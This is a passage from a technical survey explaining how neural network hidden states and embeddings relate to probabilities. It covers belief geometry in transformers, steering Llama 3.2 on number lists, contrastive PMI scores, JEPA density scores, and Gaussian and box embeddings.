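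Joining the layers also makes the regression more flexible. In a space of at least 35 dimensions, 36 clusters of points can be independent enough that a linear map with a constant could move them to any 36 targets. The good fit is therefore solid evidence that the network distinguishes beliefs with identical next-token predictions, but weaker evidence that it arranges them in the shape of the simplex. The shape could be tested by randomly reassigning the 36 targets among the clusters and refitting the regression. If the new fits were equally good, the original fit would be little evidence for the simplex shape.

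Good prediction also does not require a linear arrangement. Shai and colleagues cite a network by Rick Goldstein, who set the weights by hand so that it predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear arrangement was found in trained networks.

### Several hidden causes at once

A text has many hidden causes, such as its language, subject and genre, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of causes. Five causes with three possible states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a joint belief has 242 independent entries. If the causes are independent once the tokens are known, five separate beliefs hold the same information in 10 dimensions, with two independent entries per belief.

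*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a transformer learns joint beliefs about several independent processes or separate beliefs about each. Every token in the training data arbitrarily encoded a combination of five outputs, one from each of five independent processes, and nothing in the data revealed this composition. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the hidden states, whereas joint beliefs would have required 135. The beliefs about different processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. Larger networks, which had enough dimensions for joint beliefs, gave similar results.

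The softmax formula explains part of this. The probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five parts, so its log-probability is a sum, and the network can build each logit by adding five separate contributions. Three of the processes have three possible outputs and two have four, so the log-odds vary in at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions. But the formula doesn't explain why the network barely uses its other dimensions.

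It also doesn't explain the results when the researchers randomly replaced some tokens, so that separate beliefs no longer contained all the useful information. The hidden states still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, and later expanded in the cases where the loss was greatest. This is good evidence that training favours separate beliefs even when this makes predictions somewhat less accurate. Recurrent networks of some sizes behaved similarly, but the pattern was less clear in others. Like Mess3, however, these processes can't show whether hidden states contain more than predictions, because each separate belief corresponds to exactly one distribution over the next output of its process.

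*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to causes that influence each other, in this case artificial agents that receive one another's outputs as inputs. The researchers prove that an observer who sees all the outputs can track a separate belief for each agent, provided the beliefs start out independent. In a transformer trained on two such agents, linear regression recovered both beliefs from the last layer with an R² of at least 0.992. In a ring of agents that pass messages along, the number of dimensions grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, as it should for separate beliefs.

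Hiding one agent's outputs makes prediction harder because the observer can no longer update the two beliefs separately. In one set of examples, the correct beliefs varied in about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the transformers used an average of 27 dimensions instead of 16. So the geometry depends on both the source and which outputs appear in the training data.

### Numbers from a normal distribution

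The networks above were all trained on data that the researchers had designed. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) instead studied Llama 3.2, an existing language model from Meta. They gave it lists such as "533, 460, 689, 432", drawn from a normal distribution and rounded to whole numbers between 0 and 999. Each of these numbers is a single token, so the model's next-token probabilities can be compared directly with the distribution that produced the list. After about 100 numbers, the two were close. Sarfati and colleagues note that a hundred draws give only a rough outline of the bell curve, and suggest that the model starts with a bias towards normal distributions.

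They collected hidden states for lists with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100, and for lists with a mean of 500 and standard deviations from 20 to 200. The hidden states in each series formed a smooth but strongly curved set. This curvature is a more robust finding than an angle or a distance, because an invertible linear change of coordinates can alter angles and distances but can't straighten a curve.

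The researchers trained probes to tell apart nine values of the mean, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the spread held constant. Accuracy was 0.87 at layer 0, the earliest, and 0.99 at layer 15, the last, compared with 0.11 for guessing. A probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 also worked on nearby pairs of values but did worse on pairs farther away, so a single direction can't represent the whole range. The researchers also tried to predict hidden states for new combinations of mean and spread by adding the separate effects of each. The predictions didn't match the actual hidden states, possibly because the two effects interact.

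The high accuracy at layer 0 may only reflect a summary of the input, since the average of the numbers is a property of the text as well as the centre of the prediction. It doesn't show that the model has already formed a forecast at that layer.

In another experiment, the mean of the listed numbers changed without warning from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value. The spread of its predictions first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Sarfati and colleagues compared this with an ideal Bayesian observer who assumes that one fixed normal distribution produced the whole list. The model adapted much faster than this observer, who would still predict a mean of about 392 and a standard deviation of about 196 after 300 numbers from the new distribution.

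This rules out only one form of Bayesian updating. An observer who allows for sudden changes, like the observer of the swapped coins, gives more weight to recent numbers and would also adapt quickly. When a list switched back and forth several times, the model responded faster to the later switches, as expected of an observer who learns that switches occur.

### Steering along a line and along a curve

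Sarfati and colleagues then tried to change the predicted mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. To steer in a straight line, they subtracted the average last-layer state for a mean of 300 from the average for a mean of 700, and added half the difference to the hidden state. This moved the mean to 500 but made the distribution much too wide. When they instead followed a smooth curve through the average hidden states for the means in between, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

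The curve's success is expected, because it takes the hidden state to the region where lists with a mean of 500 normally put it. The straight line's failure is more informative, and it is rather puzzling given the softmax formula. The midpoint of two last hidden states corresponds to the geometric mean of their output probabilities, as in the Paris and Berlin example. For exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100, this gives a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, which is the target. The model's last normalisation step could make the result narrower, but not much wider.

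One possible explanation is that the model's distributions are inaccurate in their tails. In an exact normal distribution around 700, the number 300 is about 3,000 times less likely than 700, which makes 500 7.4 times as likely as 300 at the midpoint. If the model made 300 only 150 times less likely than 700, the factor at the midpoint would drop to 1.7, and the distribution there would be almost flat between 300 and 700. Errors of this size are plausible because training does little to correct the probabilities of such unlikely tokens.

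Sarfati and colleagues attribute the failure to the curvature of the set of hidden states, and the two explanations are compatible. If the predicted distributions were exactly normal with the same spread, the log-odds between any two numbers would change linearly with the mean. The part of the last hidden state that determines the prediction would then move in a straight line as the mean changed, whereas inaccurate tails would make that path curve.

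Steering with the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 also made the distribution too wide. This method has the same type mismatch as ordinary probe steering. A smooth path built from all nine probes worked better, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

### Probabilities or log-odds

A probe can be linear in the probabilities of a belief or in their log-odds. Shai and colleagues (2024) fitted probabilities directly. Zhang and colleagues put a softmax after the linear layer, so their probe was linear in log-odds. Both approaches worked, but on different networks trained on different sources, so their scores can't be compared.

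Beliefs about a source that never changes, such as a single coin, are easier to update when they are stored as log-odds, because each update is an addition and attention can easily add up contributions from earlier tokens. Storing beliefs as probabilities makes it easier to average the predictions of several possible sources, because the average is a sum weighted by those probabilities. The softmax at the output needs the log-odds of tokens, however, so a network that stores probabilities still has to take the logarithm of that sum.

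A good linear fit is also weak evidence about whether hidden states store probabilities or log-odds, because the two are almost linearly related in the middle of their range. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, a straight line predicts the probability from the log-odds with an R² of 0.998. Between 0.01 and 0.99, the R² is still about 0.95. The two differ clearly only near certainty, where going from 0.99 to 0.9999 hardly changes the probability but doubles the log-odds, from 4.6 to 9.2. To distinguish them, one would have to fit both kinds of probe to the same hidden states on sequences that lead to near-certain beliefs. Hidden states could also contain both formats, perhaps in different layers.

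### From decoding a belief to showing its use

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Ehrlich and colleagues tested directly whether the network uses these beliefs, with a method they call belief patching. They took the hidden state for one sequence and replaced the part that encodes the belief about one agent with the belief from another sequence. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities with those that an exact Bayesian calculation gives for the new combination of beliefs. Patching closed about 98% of the gap between the model's original predictions and the calculated ones. Mixing the old and new beliefs in different proportions gave intermediate predictions.

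This is stronger evidence than any probe score, because it shows that the predictions depend on the belief as probability theory requires. But it didn't work for every process they tried. It also tests only the step from a belief to a prediction, not how the network arrives at the belief. Shai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that they had not tested whether the transformer performs Bayesian updating.

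Exact updating is sequential, since each new belief depends on the previous one. A transformer's attention instead combines all earlier positions in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes an algorithm for updating beliefs within the limits of attention, and reports that transformers' behaviour matches the algorithm's predictions. If so, the hidden states can resemble exact beliefs without the network updating step by step.

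### From artificial sources to natural text

The sources in the 2024 study had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens, and a text has far more possible hidden causes than the model's hidden state has dimensions. Shai and colleagues conclude that any belief state for natural language must be compressed. In their 2026 paper, they suggest that this puts large models under extreme pressure to store separate beliefs, which need far fewer dimensions. The suggestion is reasonable, but their measurements come from small networks.

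Natural text also has no known source to compare the hidden states with. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce exactly the same sequences, and each has its own hidden states to form beliefs about. Ehrlich and colleagues similarly prove that any pair of token streams can be described as the behaviour of two of their agents responding to each other. Separate beliefs in a language model would therefore be evidence that the text can be described compactly, but not that it had two authors. Defining the belief state as the distribution over all possible continuations avoids the choice of source, but nobody can calculate that distribution for real text.

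The experiments with Llama 3.2 show that a model trained on ordinary text can form something like a belief about a hidden source. But they cover only lists of numbers, where the mean and spread provide an obvious scale. Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether comparable scales exist for natural language.

The most direct evidence from natural text concerns topics. In the journal version of *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that large language models encode the mixture of topics in a document, in both artificial and natural collections of text. The probe's target was the mixture inferred by latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model that ignores word order, so the result shows that two models agree, not that the language model recovered a known cause. Topics are also easier to infer than most hidden causes, and a belief about the writer's next argument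 would be a harder test. A document that contains "asteroid", "orbit" and "telescope" is probably about space, and even a plain average of its word vectors would reveal much of that.

Shai and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Koyena Pal and others, which found that a single hidden state in a language model contains information about several future tokens. Intermediate layers gave the most accurate predictions of tokens further ahead. This fits the Random–Random–XOR result, where the last layer had lost distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next token.

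## Embedding models other than next-word predictors

The hidden states in the last section came from networks trained to predict tokens, but many widely used embeddings do not. Search programs compare a question with stored passages, CLIP compares pictures with captions, and some image and video encoders learn only by predicting other vectors. These networks have no softmax over a fixed vocabulary, so how their vectors relate to probability depends on the training objective.

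### Contrastive models and the density ratio

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for texts. In training, it receives a batch of N images with their N captions, and for each image it must pick out the right caption. Many text-retrieval embedders learn the same way from questions and the passages that answer them. The model scores a pair by the cosine of the two embeddings, divided by a positive number τ, the temperature:

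s(x, y) = cos(x, y) / τ

The loss for an image x with the correct caption y is

L = −log [exp(s(x, y)) / Σ exp(s(x, y′))]

where the sum runs over all N captions in the batch. Aaron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals introduced this loss in 2018 under the name InfoNCE.

To find the best scores, treat the batch as a guessing game. The right caption comes from p(y | x), the distribution of captions for this image. The others belong to unrelated images, so they come from p(y), the distribution of captions in general. If caption i is the right one, the probability of drawing this particular list is

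p(yᵢ | x) × (product of p(yⱼ) over the other captions) = [p(yᵢ | x) / p(yᵢ)] × (product of p(yⱼ) over all captions)

The last product is the same whichever caption is right, and before looking, each one is equally likely to be right. By Bayes' rule,

p(i is right | x and the list) = r(x, yᵢ) / Σ r(x, yⱼ), where r(x, y) = p(y | x) / p(y)

The average loss is lowest when the softmax gives exactly these probabilities. That requires exp(s) to be proportional to r, so

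s(x, y) = log [p(y | x) / p(y)] + c(x)

The term c(x) can be any function of the image alone, because it cancels in the softmax. The first term is the PMI, as in the word2vec result.

If c(x) is 0, a score of 3 means that the caption is e³, or about 20, times more likely for this image than for a random one. For a caption with a general probability of one in a million, that is still only 0.00002. The ratio can also rank captions differently from their probabilities:

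| Caption | p(y) | Score | Ratio | p(y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | 0.001 | 3 | 20 | 0.02 |
| a border collie catching a red frisbee | 0.000001 | 8 | 2,981 | 0.003 |

The model ranks the second caption higher, although people are about seven times more likely to write the first for this picture. This usually helps a search engine, because a specific match is more useful than a common one.

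CLIP also trains in the other direction, picking the right image for each caption. The same scores must then equal the PMI plus a term that depends only on the caption. Both conditions can hold only if the extra term is the same for every image and caption, so at the optimum CLIP's scores equal PMI plus a constant. Cosine is symmetric, which rules it out as a measure of p(y | x) but suits PMI, because p(y | x) / p(y) equals p(x | y) / p(x).

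### Temperature and candidates

Cosines only run from −1 to 1, so without a temperature the scores of two captions could differ by at most 2, and their probabilities by a factor of at most 7.4. In the batches of 32,768 pairs that CLIP trained on, the right caption could then never get a probability above about 0.0002. CLIP learns its temperature during training, and in the published models it is about 0.01. At that temperature, a difference of 0.03 between two cosines becomes a difference of 3 between scores, which makes one caption 20 times as probable as the other. At a temperature of 0.1, the same difference would make it only 1.35 times as probable. This may be one reason why the same cosine meant such different things in the six encoders that Tacheny compared.

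The softmax over a list of captions gives the probability that each is the right one, assuming that exactly one of them is. A photograph of a fox can therefore get 0.95 for "dog" if the other options are "cat" and "car". The softmax also assumes that all the options were equally likely before the image was seen. If "wolf" scores 4 and "husky" scores 3, the softmax gives "wolf" a probability of 0.73. In a collection with 99 huskies for every wolf, the same scores correspond to a probability of about 0.03. Adding the logarithm of each label's frequency to its score corrects this, but requires knowing the frequencies.

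Retrieval embedders often train against "hard negatives", passages chosen because they resemble the right answer. The distribution of these passages then replaces p(y) in the derivation. The score for a passage about interest rates would measure how much more likely it is than other passages about interest rates, instead of comparing it with chance.

Training also constrains large ratios only loosely. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 wrong captions, whose ratios average 1. A right caption with a ratio of 100,000 should get a probability of 0.990, and one with a ratio of a million should get 0.999, so confusing the two adds almost nothing to the loss. *Mutual Information Estimators for Optimal Joint Embeddings*, a conference talk by Paarth Gulati, interprets contrastive objectives as estimators of mutual information, the average log-ratio over matching pairs. The same limit appears in the InfoNCE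 estimate, which can't exceed the log of the batch size, or 10.4 for CLIP.

### Predicting vectors without probabilities

In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns one view of an input, such as an image with parts masked out, into a vector. A second network, the predictor, uses this vector to predict the embedding of another view, such as the missing parts. The loss is a distance between the predicted and actual embeddings, and the model has no list of candidates to score, so it outputs no probabilities.

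Yann LeCun made the case for this design in a 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". A language model can score every possible next token and divide by the total, but nobody can do that for every possible next frame of a video. Most of the detail in a frame also isn't worth predicting. In a video of a car driving past trees, the car's path matters but the movement of each leaf doesn't, and an encoder can leave the leaves out of its embeddings. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) summarise the argument in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* by saying that pixel-perfect prediction wastes capacity.

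A single predicted vector doesn't express uncertainty. Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, points out that the best prediction under squared error is the average of the possible targets. If a ball is equally likely to roll left, with embedding (−1, 0), or right, with embedding (1, 0), the best prediction is (0, 0), which may not correspond to any possible movement of the ball. *VJEPA* (2026) instead predicts a distribution over embeddings, which can represent both possibilities if it is flexible enough.

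A model can also make its embeddings trivially predictable by giving every input the same vector, so training has to prevent this collapse. *VJEPA* proves that a collapsed context encoder is never optimal, but the proof assumes that the target encoder already gives different distributions for different inputs. Other methods push the embeddings apart or force them to follow a chosen distribution.

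### Reading density from the encoder's stretching

Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian Embeddings* that preventing collapse also makes the encoder learn p(x), the density of its training data. Their argument covers a broad family of models, including CLIP-style ones, whose training pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction.

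A one-dimensional example shows why this could work. Suppose half of all inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other half between 1 and 10, and the encoder must spread them all evenly over an interval of length 1. The inputs between 0 and 1 need half of that interval, so the encoder multiplies distances among them by 0.5. The others share the remaining half, so it multiplies their distances by 0.5 / 9, or 0.056. These two factors are exactly the densities of the data in the two regions. In general, the density of the embeddings is the density of the data divided by the local stretching:

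p(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

If the left side is constant, p(x) must be proportional to the stretching.

With many dimensions, the Jacobian J(x) takes the place of the slope. This matrix gives the effect of a small change in the input on the embedding. Its singular values σₖ are the factors by which it stretches steps in different perpendicular directions, and their product gives the change in volume. JEPA-SCORE is the logarithm of that product:

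JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σ log σₖ(J(x))

An image with singular values of 4, 2 and 0.5 has a score of log 4, or 1.39. One with 2, 1 and 0.5 has a score of 0, so the first image should lie in a region four times as dense.

The derivation needs the embeddings to have constant density, which a Gaussian doesn't. Balestriero and colleagues reply that in many dimensions, nearly all of a Gaussian's points lie close to a sphere, evenly spread over its surface. But in 768 dimensions, the log-density at those points still varies with a standard deviation of about 20, and JEPA-SCORE leaves out this variation. The omission matters little if the stretching term varies much more. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, checked this in Glow, an image model for which both terms are known exactly. Glow's ranking of images by density had a correlation of 0.9975 with the stretching term and 0.588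 with the Gaussian term.

A second gap is that encoders map many inputs to the same embedding. Only the total density of those inputs has to be correct, so the encoder can overestimate one input's density and underestimate another's. Balestriero and colleagues answer that a JEPA gives different views of one original image the same embedding, so the total still gives the density of the original images. This holds exactly only if training reaches its optimum.

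The score does avoid one problem from earlier sections, because an invertible linear change of the embedding coordinates doesn't change the ranking of inputs. Such a change multiplies every volume by the same factor, provided the Jacobian has full rank. The input coordinates do matter, however. For example, recording brightness on a logarithmic scale would change the densities and could change their order.

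### What the scores track in practice

Balestriero and colleagues first tested the score on artificial data from mixtures of Gaussians, where the true density is known. The correlation between the score and the true log-density ranged from 0.64, with 64 dimensions and 512 samples, to 0.94, with 128 dimensions and 4,096 samples. More data usually raised the correlation, but with 256 dimensions it fell from 0.82 with the smallest sample to 0.76 with the largest.

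For large pretrained models, the true density is unknown, and the researchers describe their evidence as qualitative. They ranked the images within ImageNet classes using DINOv2, two versions of I-JEPA, and MetaCLIP. The models largely agreed on which images ranked highest and lowest. In the bird classes, flying birds scored high and sitting birds scored low. Pictures of galaxies and handwritten digits, which are unlike most of the training images, generally scored lower than ImageNet pictures.

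Image simplicity could also explain the flying birds, since a bird in flight often has plain sky behind it. Lu and colleagues found that many kinds of network give higher density to simpler images. On CIFAR-10, the I-JEPA ranking had a correlation of 0.58 with how well JPEG compresses each image. DINOv2 followed the pattern on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, which Lu and colleagues attribute to enlarging the small CIFAR-10 images for the model.

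A preference for simple images could be correct. Efficient compression gives short codes to probable inputs, so an image that compresses well may have a high density. But Lu and colleagues also retrained three other image models on only the 10% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest density, which are the most complex ones. The new rankings of test images still correlated with the original ones at 0.80 to 1.00. Two of the three models kept much the same ranking even after training on a single complex image, so their scores can't simply reflect how common simple images were in training. None of the three was a JEPA, though, and simplicity doesn't explain why handwritten digits, which are among the simplest images, scored low in the earlier test.

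An input can also have high density without being typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But a typical sequence has about 60 heads, because vastly more sequences have about that many. Similarly, a plain picture can have a higher density than any single cluttered picture, even though cluttered pictures are more common.

*Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) found a related problem when it used V-JEPA 2, a video model, to find unusual driving clips. Its novelty score was based on predicting masked embeddings, not on JEPA-SCORE. Average precision was 0.89 when the test mixed several datasets, but 0.29 within a single dataset, where guessing would give about 0.24. The score mostly distinguished one dataset from another. Separating galaxy images from ImageNet pictures is similarly weak evidence that JEPA-SCORE can rank the pictures within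 ImageNet.

Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, nonetheless use the score to produce rare images, by steering an image generator towards pictures with low scores. Computing all the singular values at every step would be too slow, so they use only about ten of the largest. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest scores under DINOv2, 15 were birds, many of them ostriches, and 6 were planes, including stealth aircraft. Park and Um take this as a sign of real-world rarity. But DINOv2 on CIFAR-10 is the combination whose ranking disagreed with the other models in Lu and colleagues' tests. A count of ostriches in DINOv2's training data would be better evidence. Adding 30,000 of the generated images to the training data of a face-attribute classifier did raise its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.746 to 0.775.

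In *LeCellModel*, Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (2026) apply the score more cautiously to measurements of gene activity in single cells. They treat it as a relative measure of how typical a cell is, because their data violate the theory's assumptions. In heart tissue, more common cell types had higher average scores (rank correlation 0.86). In another test, they mixed immune cells exposed to a signalling protein with unexposed cells, without labelling them. When exposed cells made up 3% to 10% of the mixture, the score was better than seven other methods at identifying them in all three cases with an established biological response.

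Its performance hardly changed as the exposed cells became more common, which is useful for detection. But making a group of cells ten times as common should also raise its true density about tenfold, so stable detection doesn't confirm that the score measures density. Karin and colleagues also suggest that some rare states score low because the encoder represents them using only a few genes, so the Jacobian has few strong directions. They acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish rare cells from cells the model is merely uncertain about.

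### Why aim for a Gaussian

Most JEPAs prevent collapse indirectly and have no exact target distribution for their embeddings. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) propose making the embeddings Gaussian. They argue that a Gaussian serves best when nobody knows what the embeddings will be used for, and their argument does not depend on density.

Suppose a linear probe learns one weight for each direction from noisy labels. The error variance of each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the embeddings in that direction. If two directions each have a variance of 1, the error variances add up to 1 + 1 = 2 units. If the directions have variances of 1.8 and 0.2, which have the same total, the error variances add up to 0.56 + 5 = 5.56 units. Equal spread in all directions is therefore the safest choice. For some nonlinear probes, such as averaging the labels of nearby points,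 Balestriero and LeCun prove that the Gaussian is the unique best shape. Unequal spread may still work better for a particular task if the relevant information lies in the high-variance directions.

LeJEPA enforces the Gaussian shape by projecting the embeddings onto many random lines and comparing the distribution along each line with a normal curve. *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) explains that, by a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a distribution is Gaussian if its projections are normal in every direction. Enforcing this shape makes the premise of JEPA-SCORE more realistic. When Karin and colleagues instead used a method that controls only the averages and covariances, the share of a rare type of immune cell among the 1% of cells with the lowest scores fell from 69% to 37%.

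Klindt and colleagues prove that Gaussian embeddings can also recover the hidden variables behind the data. They imagine a world with hidden variables z, such as an object's position, which an unknown process turns into images. Two related images come from two related states:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the states. If z is Gaussian, the best possible LeJEPA embedding is z itself, apart from a rotation or reflection. Any nonlinear distortion makes related images agree less. With ρ = 0.9, a linear function of z has a correlation of 0.9 between the two images, a purely quadratic one 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.73.

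This result fixes angles and distances, which a softmax model's output probabilities do not. The guarantee requires a world in which the hidden variables are independent, their distribution is the same in both views, and each changes by adding independent noise. Klindt and colleagues prove that among worlds of this kind, only Gaussian ones always allow linear recovery.

In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (September 2026), Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues showed that this uniqueness does not extend to hidden variables on curved spaces. A direction, for example, is a point on a sphere, and embeddings spread evenly over a sphere recover it just as well, up to a rotation or reflection. They trained encoders on images of three artificial worlds, whose hidden variables were a robot's position (Gaussian), the direction from which a camera sees an object (sphere), and the two joint angles of an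 arm (torus, the surface of a ring). The table shows how well a linear probe recovered each hidden variable, where 1 is perfect.

| Hidden variable | Gaussian target | Spherical target | Toroidal target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Viewing direction | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Two joint angles | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

The 0.996 comes from the five of ten runs that succeeded. The other five averaged 0.597.

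Much of the Gaussian target's deficit comes from having too few dimensions. A direction takes three coordinates, and two joint angles take four (the sine and cosine of each), but the Gaussian target had only two. Keeping two of three coordinates would give a score of about 0.67, and two of four would give 0.50, almost exactly the results in the table. A fairer test of shape used a product of two spheres with 128 intrinsic dimensions and gave one Gaussian target enough coordinates for the whole space. That target scored 0.795, compared with 0.967 for the matching shape.

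These results limit the uniqueness theorem but do not refute LeJEPA's argument about probes, because that argument compares embeddings that contain the same information. A spherical target might be better for density estimation because its density is exactly constant, so JEPA-SCORE would not need to approximate a Gaussian as a sphere.

### Embeddings with a spread

Another approach, which Luke Vilnis and Andrew McCallum took in 2015, builds in uncertainty by representing each word as a Gaussian distribution instead of a point, so that a word has a spread as well as a position. In one dimension, "dog" might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and "animal" a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The KL divergence is then 1.04 from "dog" to "animal" and 8.11 from "animal" to "dog". The first is smaller because the narrow distribution lies mostly within the wide one. This asymmetry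 suits the fact that dogs are animals but most animals aren't dogs.

Probabilistic embeddings represent each input as a distribution over points in the embedding space. The overlap between two such distributions is not necessarily the probability of an event. A distribution's spread can represent different things, such as a word's breadth of meaning or the model's uncertainty about a blurry photograph. As with cosine similarity, one has to test the spread on labelled examples to find out whether it predicts errors.

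Huang (2026) proposes fixing the averaging problem in JEPAs by modeling the joint density of the context and target embeddings with Gaussians. A standard formula then gives the distribution of the target for any context. With a single Gaussian, the predictions are equally uncertain for every context. For example, if both embeddings are single numbers with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, a context of 1 predicts a target of 0.8 and a context of 3 predicts 2.4, both with a variance of 0.36. A single Gaussian would also still predict a point between left and right for the rolling ball. Huang therefore also uses mixtures of several Gaussians, which can give each outcome its own peak. He shows that contrastive learning is a limiting case of this approach.

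The added flexibility makes training harder. Huang points out that the part of the loss meant to pull matching embeddings together can become constant. This term divides the embeddings' squared lengths by their covariance, and if that covariance comes from the same batch, the average is always the number of dimensions, wherever the embeddings are. His experiments use artificial data and small image datasets, so they don't establish how well the method works at scale.

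Gaussian embeddings have also been used in larger models. In "Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training" (2025), Sanghyuk Chun and colleagues trained a CLIP-like model with Gaussian embeddings on a dataset of around a billion image–caption pairs. Shorter captions generally got more uncertain embeddings, as they should, because "a dog" fits more pictures than a detailed description does. The model classified 74.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly without training on that task. Using the uncertainty of the texts, together with a few labelled examples, raised this to 75.8%.

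### Boxes whose volumes are probabilities

Box embeddings, which Vilnis and others proposed in 2018, have a more direct connection to probability. Each concept is a box inside a cube with a volume of 1. The volume of the box is the concept's probability, and the volume where two boxes overlap is their joint probability:

p(a | b) = volume(a and b) / volume(b)

Suppose the box for "animal" has a volume of 0.2 and contains the whole box for "dog", which has a volume of 0.02. Then p(animal | dog) is 1 and p(dog | animal) is 0.1. Boxes can also represent the associations that were hard to represent with cosines. Let "asteroid" cover the interval from 0.1 to 0.3, "belt" from 0.2 to 0.6 and "buckle" from 0.5 to 0.7. Then p(belt | asteroid) is 0.5, p(buckle | belt) is 0.25, and p(buckle | asteroid) is 0.

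Because all these probabilities come from volumes in the same cube, they can't contradict one another. But this consistency also ties the asymmetry between two concepts' conditional probabilities to their volumes, so boxes have the same limitation as the topic model in representing human associations such as "keg" and "beer".

Boxes with sides parallel to the axes also can't represent every set of probabilities. If every pair among three such boxes overlaps, all three must share a common region, in any number of dimensions. For example, each pair of three guards might share some shifts, though all three never work together. Three boxes can't give the right probabilities for this schedule, because the overlap of all three can be small but never zero.

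Boxes are also awkward to train. When two boxes don't touch, moving them slightly leaves their overlap at zero, so the training algorithm gets no signal about which way to move them. Later versions soften the boxes' edges or treat their corners as random, which provides a usable signal but makes the volume formula more complicated. A box also needs two numbers per dimension, and the fast search software built for dot products doesn't directly support searching by overlapping volume.

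As of 2026, box embeddings are still used mainly in research, for hierarchies of concepts and databases of facts. Gaussian embeddings have spread further in image–text research, but most search systems still store each item as a single point and compare points by cosine or dot product.

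## What it takes to interpret a vector

The volume of a box embedding is a probability because its designers defined it as one. Nobody chose what the hidden states in a language model's middle layers represent, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

### Decoding, use and explanation

Researchers decode a property by predicting it from the vector, usually with a probe. To show that the network uses the property, they have to change the part of the vector that carries it and check whether the output changes accordingly. To explain the form in which the property is stored, they have to say why training produced that form rather than another that would hold the same information.

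A probe can decode a property that the network doesn't use. Suppose the toy model's hidden state had a third entry, equal to 1 if the text contains a question mark and 0 otherwise, and the third entry of every unembedding vector were 0. A probe could detect question marks perfectly, but changing that entry of the hidden state would not affect any logit. Evidence that a network uses a property also doesn't explain why the network represents it in a particular form. The toy model uses the first coordinate of its hidden state, but the rescaled version, which gives the same probabilities, also uses its first coordinate.

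"Toy Models of Superposition", a 2022 study by Nelson Elhage and colleagues that Bau summarises, explains when a small network stores more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a network must store two features, x₁ and x₂, in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂. It can recover x₁ by setting negative values of h to zero, and x₂ by doing the same to −h. This works whenever only one of the features is present. If both equal 1, h is 0 and the network can recover neither. If the features occur independently, each in 1% of inputs, they coincide in only one input in 10,000, so sharing a dimension rarely causes errors. If each occurs in half of all inputs, they coincide in a quarter of them. In the experiments, networks shared dimensions only if the features were rare and the network could apply a nonlinear operation, such as setting negative values to zero. Otherwise they kept the most important directions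 and dropped the rest.

How often features occur therefore helps explain how a network stores them, even though h itself is not a probability. The result also gives a second reason why vectors for unrelated concepts may not be at right angles. The first is a poor choice of coordinates, which the causal inner product is meant to correct. The second is that under superposition there are more concepts than dimensions, so no choice of coordinates can put all their vectors at right angles.

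### One direction per concept, and the exceptions

Under the strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has one direction, and the size of a hidden state's component along that direction is the concept's intensity. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, uses "linear" in this sense and acknowledges that linear models often work well. Where the hypothesis holds, researchers can measure a concept with one weighted sum and change it by adding one vector.

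If the months are evenly spaced on a circle, no single direction means "one month later". For example, January could be at (1, 0), February at (0.87, 0.5), July at (−1, 0) and August at (−0.87, −0.5). The step from January to February is then (−0.13, 0.5), and the step from July to August is exactly the opposite, (0.13, −0.5). A rotation by 30 degrees, however, takes every month to the next. A straight path from January to July passes through the centre, which is equally far from all twelve months. The two coordinates are not separate concepts either, because each constrains the other. A month whose first coordinate is 0.5 must have a second coordinate of 0.87 or −0.87.

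Joshua Engels and colleagues reported circular representations of days and months in "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" (2024). Goodfire also describes a smooth curve that represents the number of characters in a line of text, and surfaces on which image models arrange colours by hue, saturation and lightness.

These exceptions are evidence against the strict form of the hypothesis, but linear probes still work on them. The weights (1, 0) give January a score of 1, February and December 0.87, and every other month less. Weights pointing in any other month's direction likewise give that month the highest score, so a linear probe with one set of weights per month, followed by a softmax, can identify the month.

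### What a probability of 0.9 refers to

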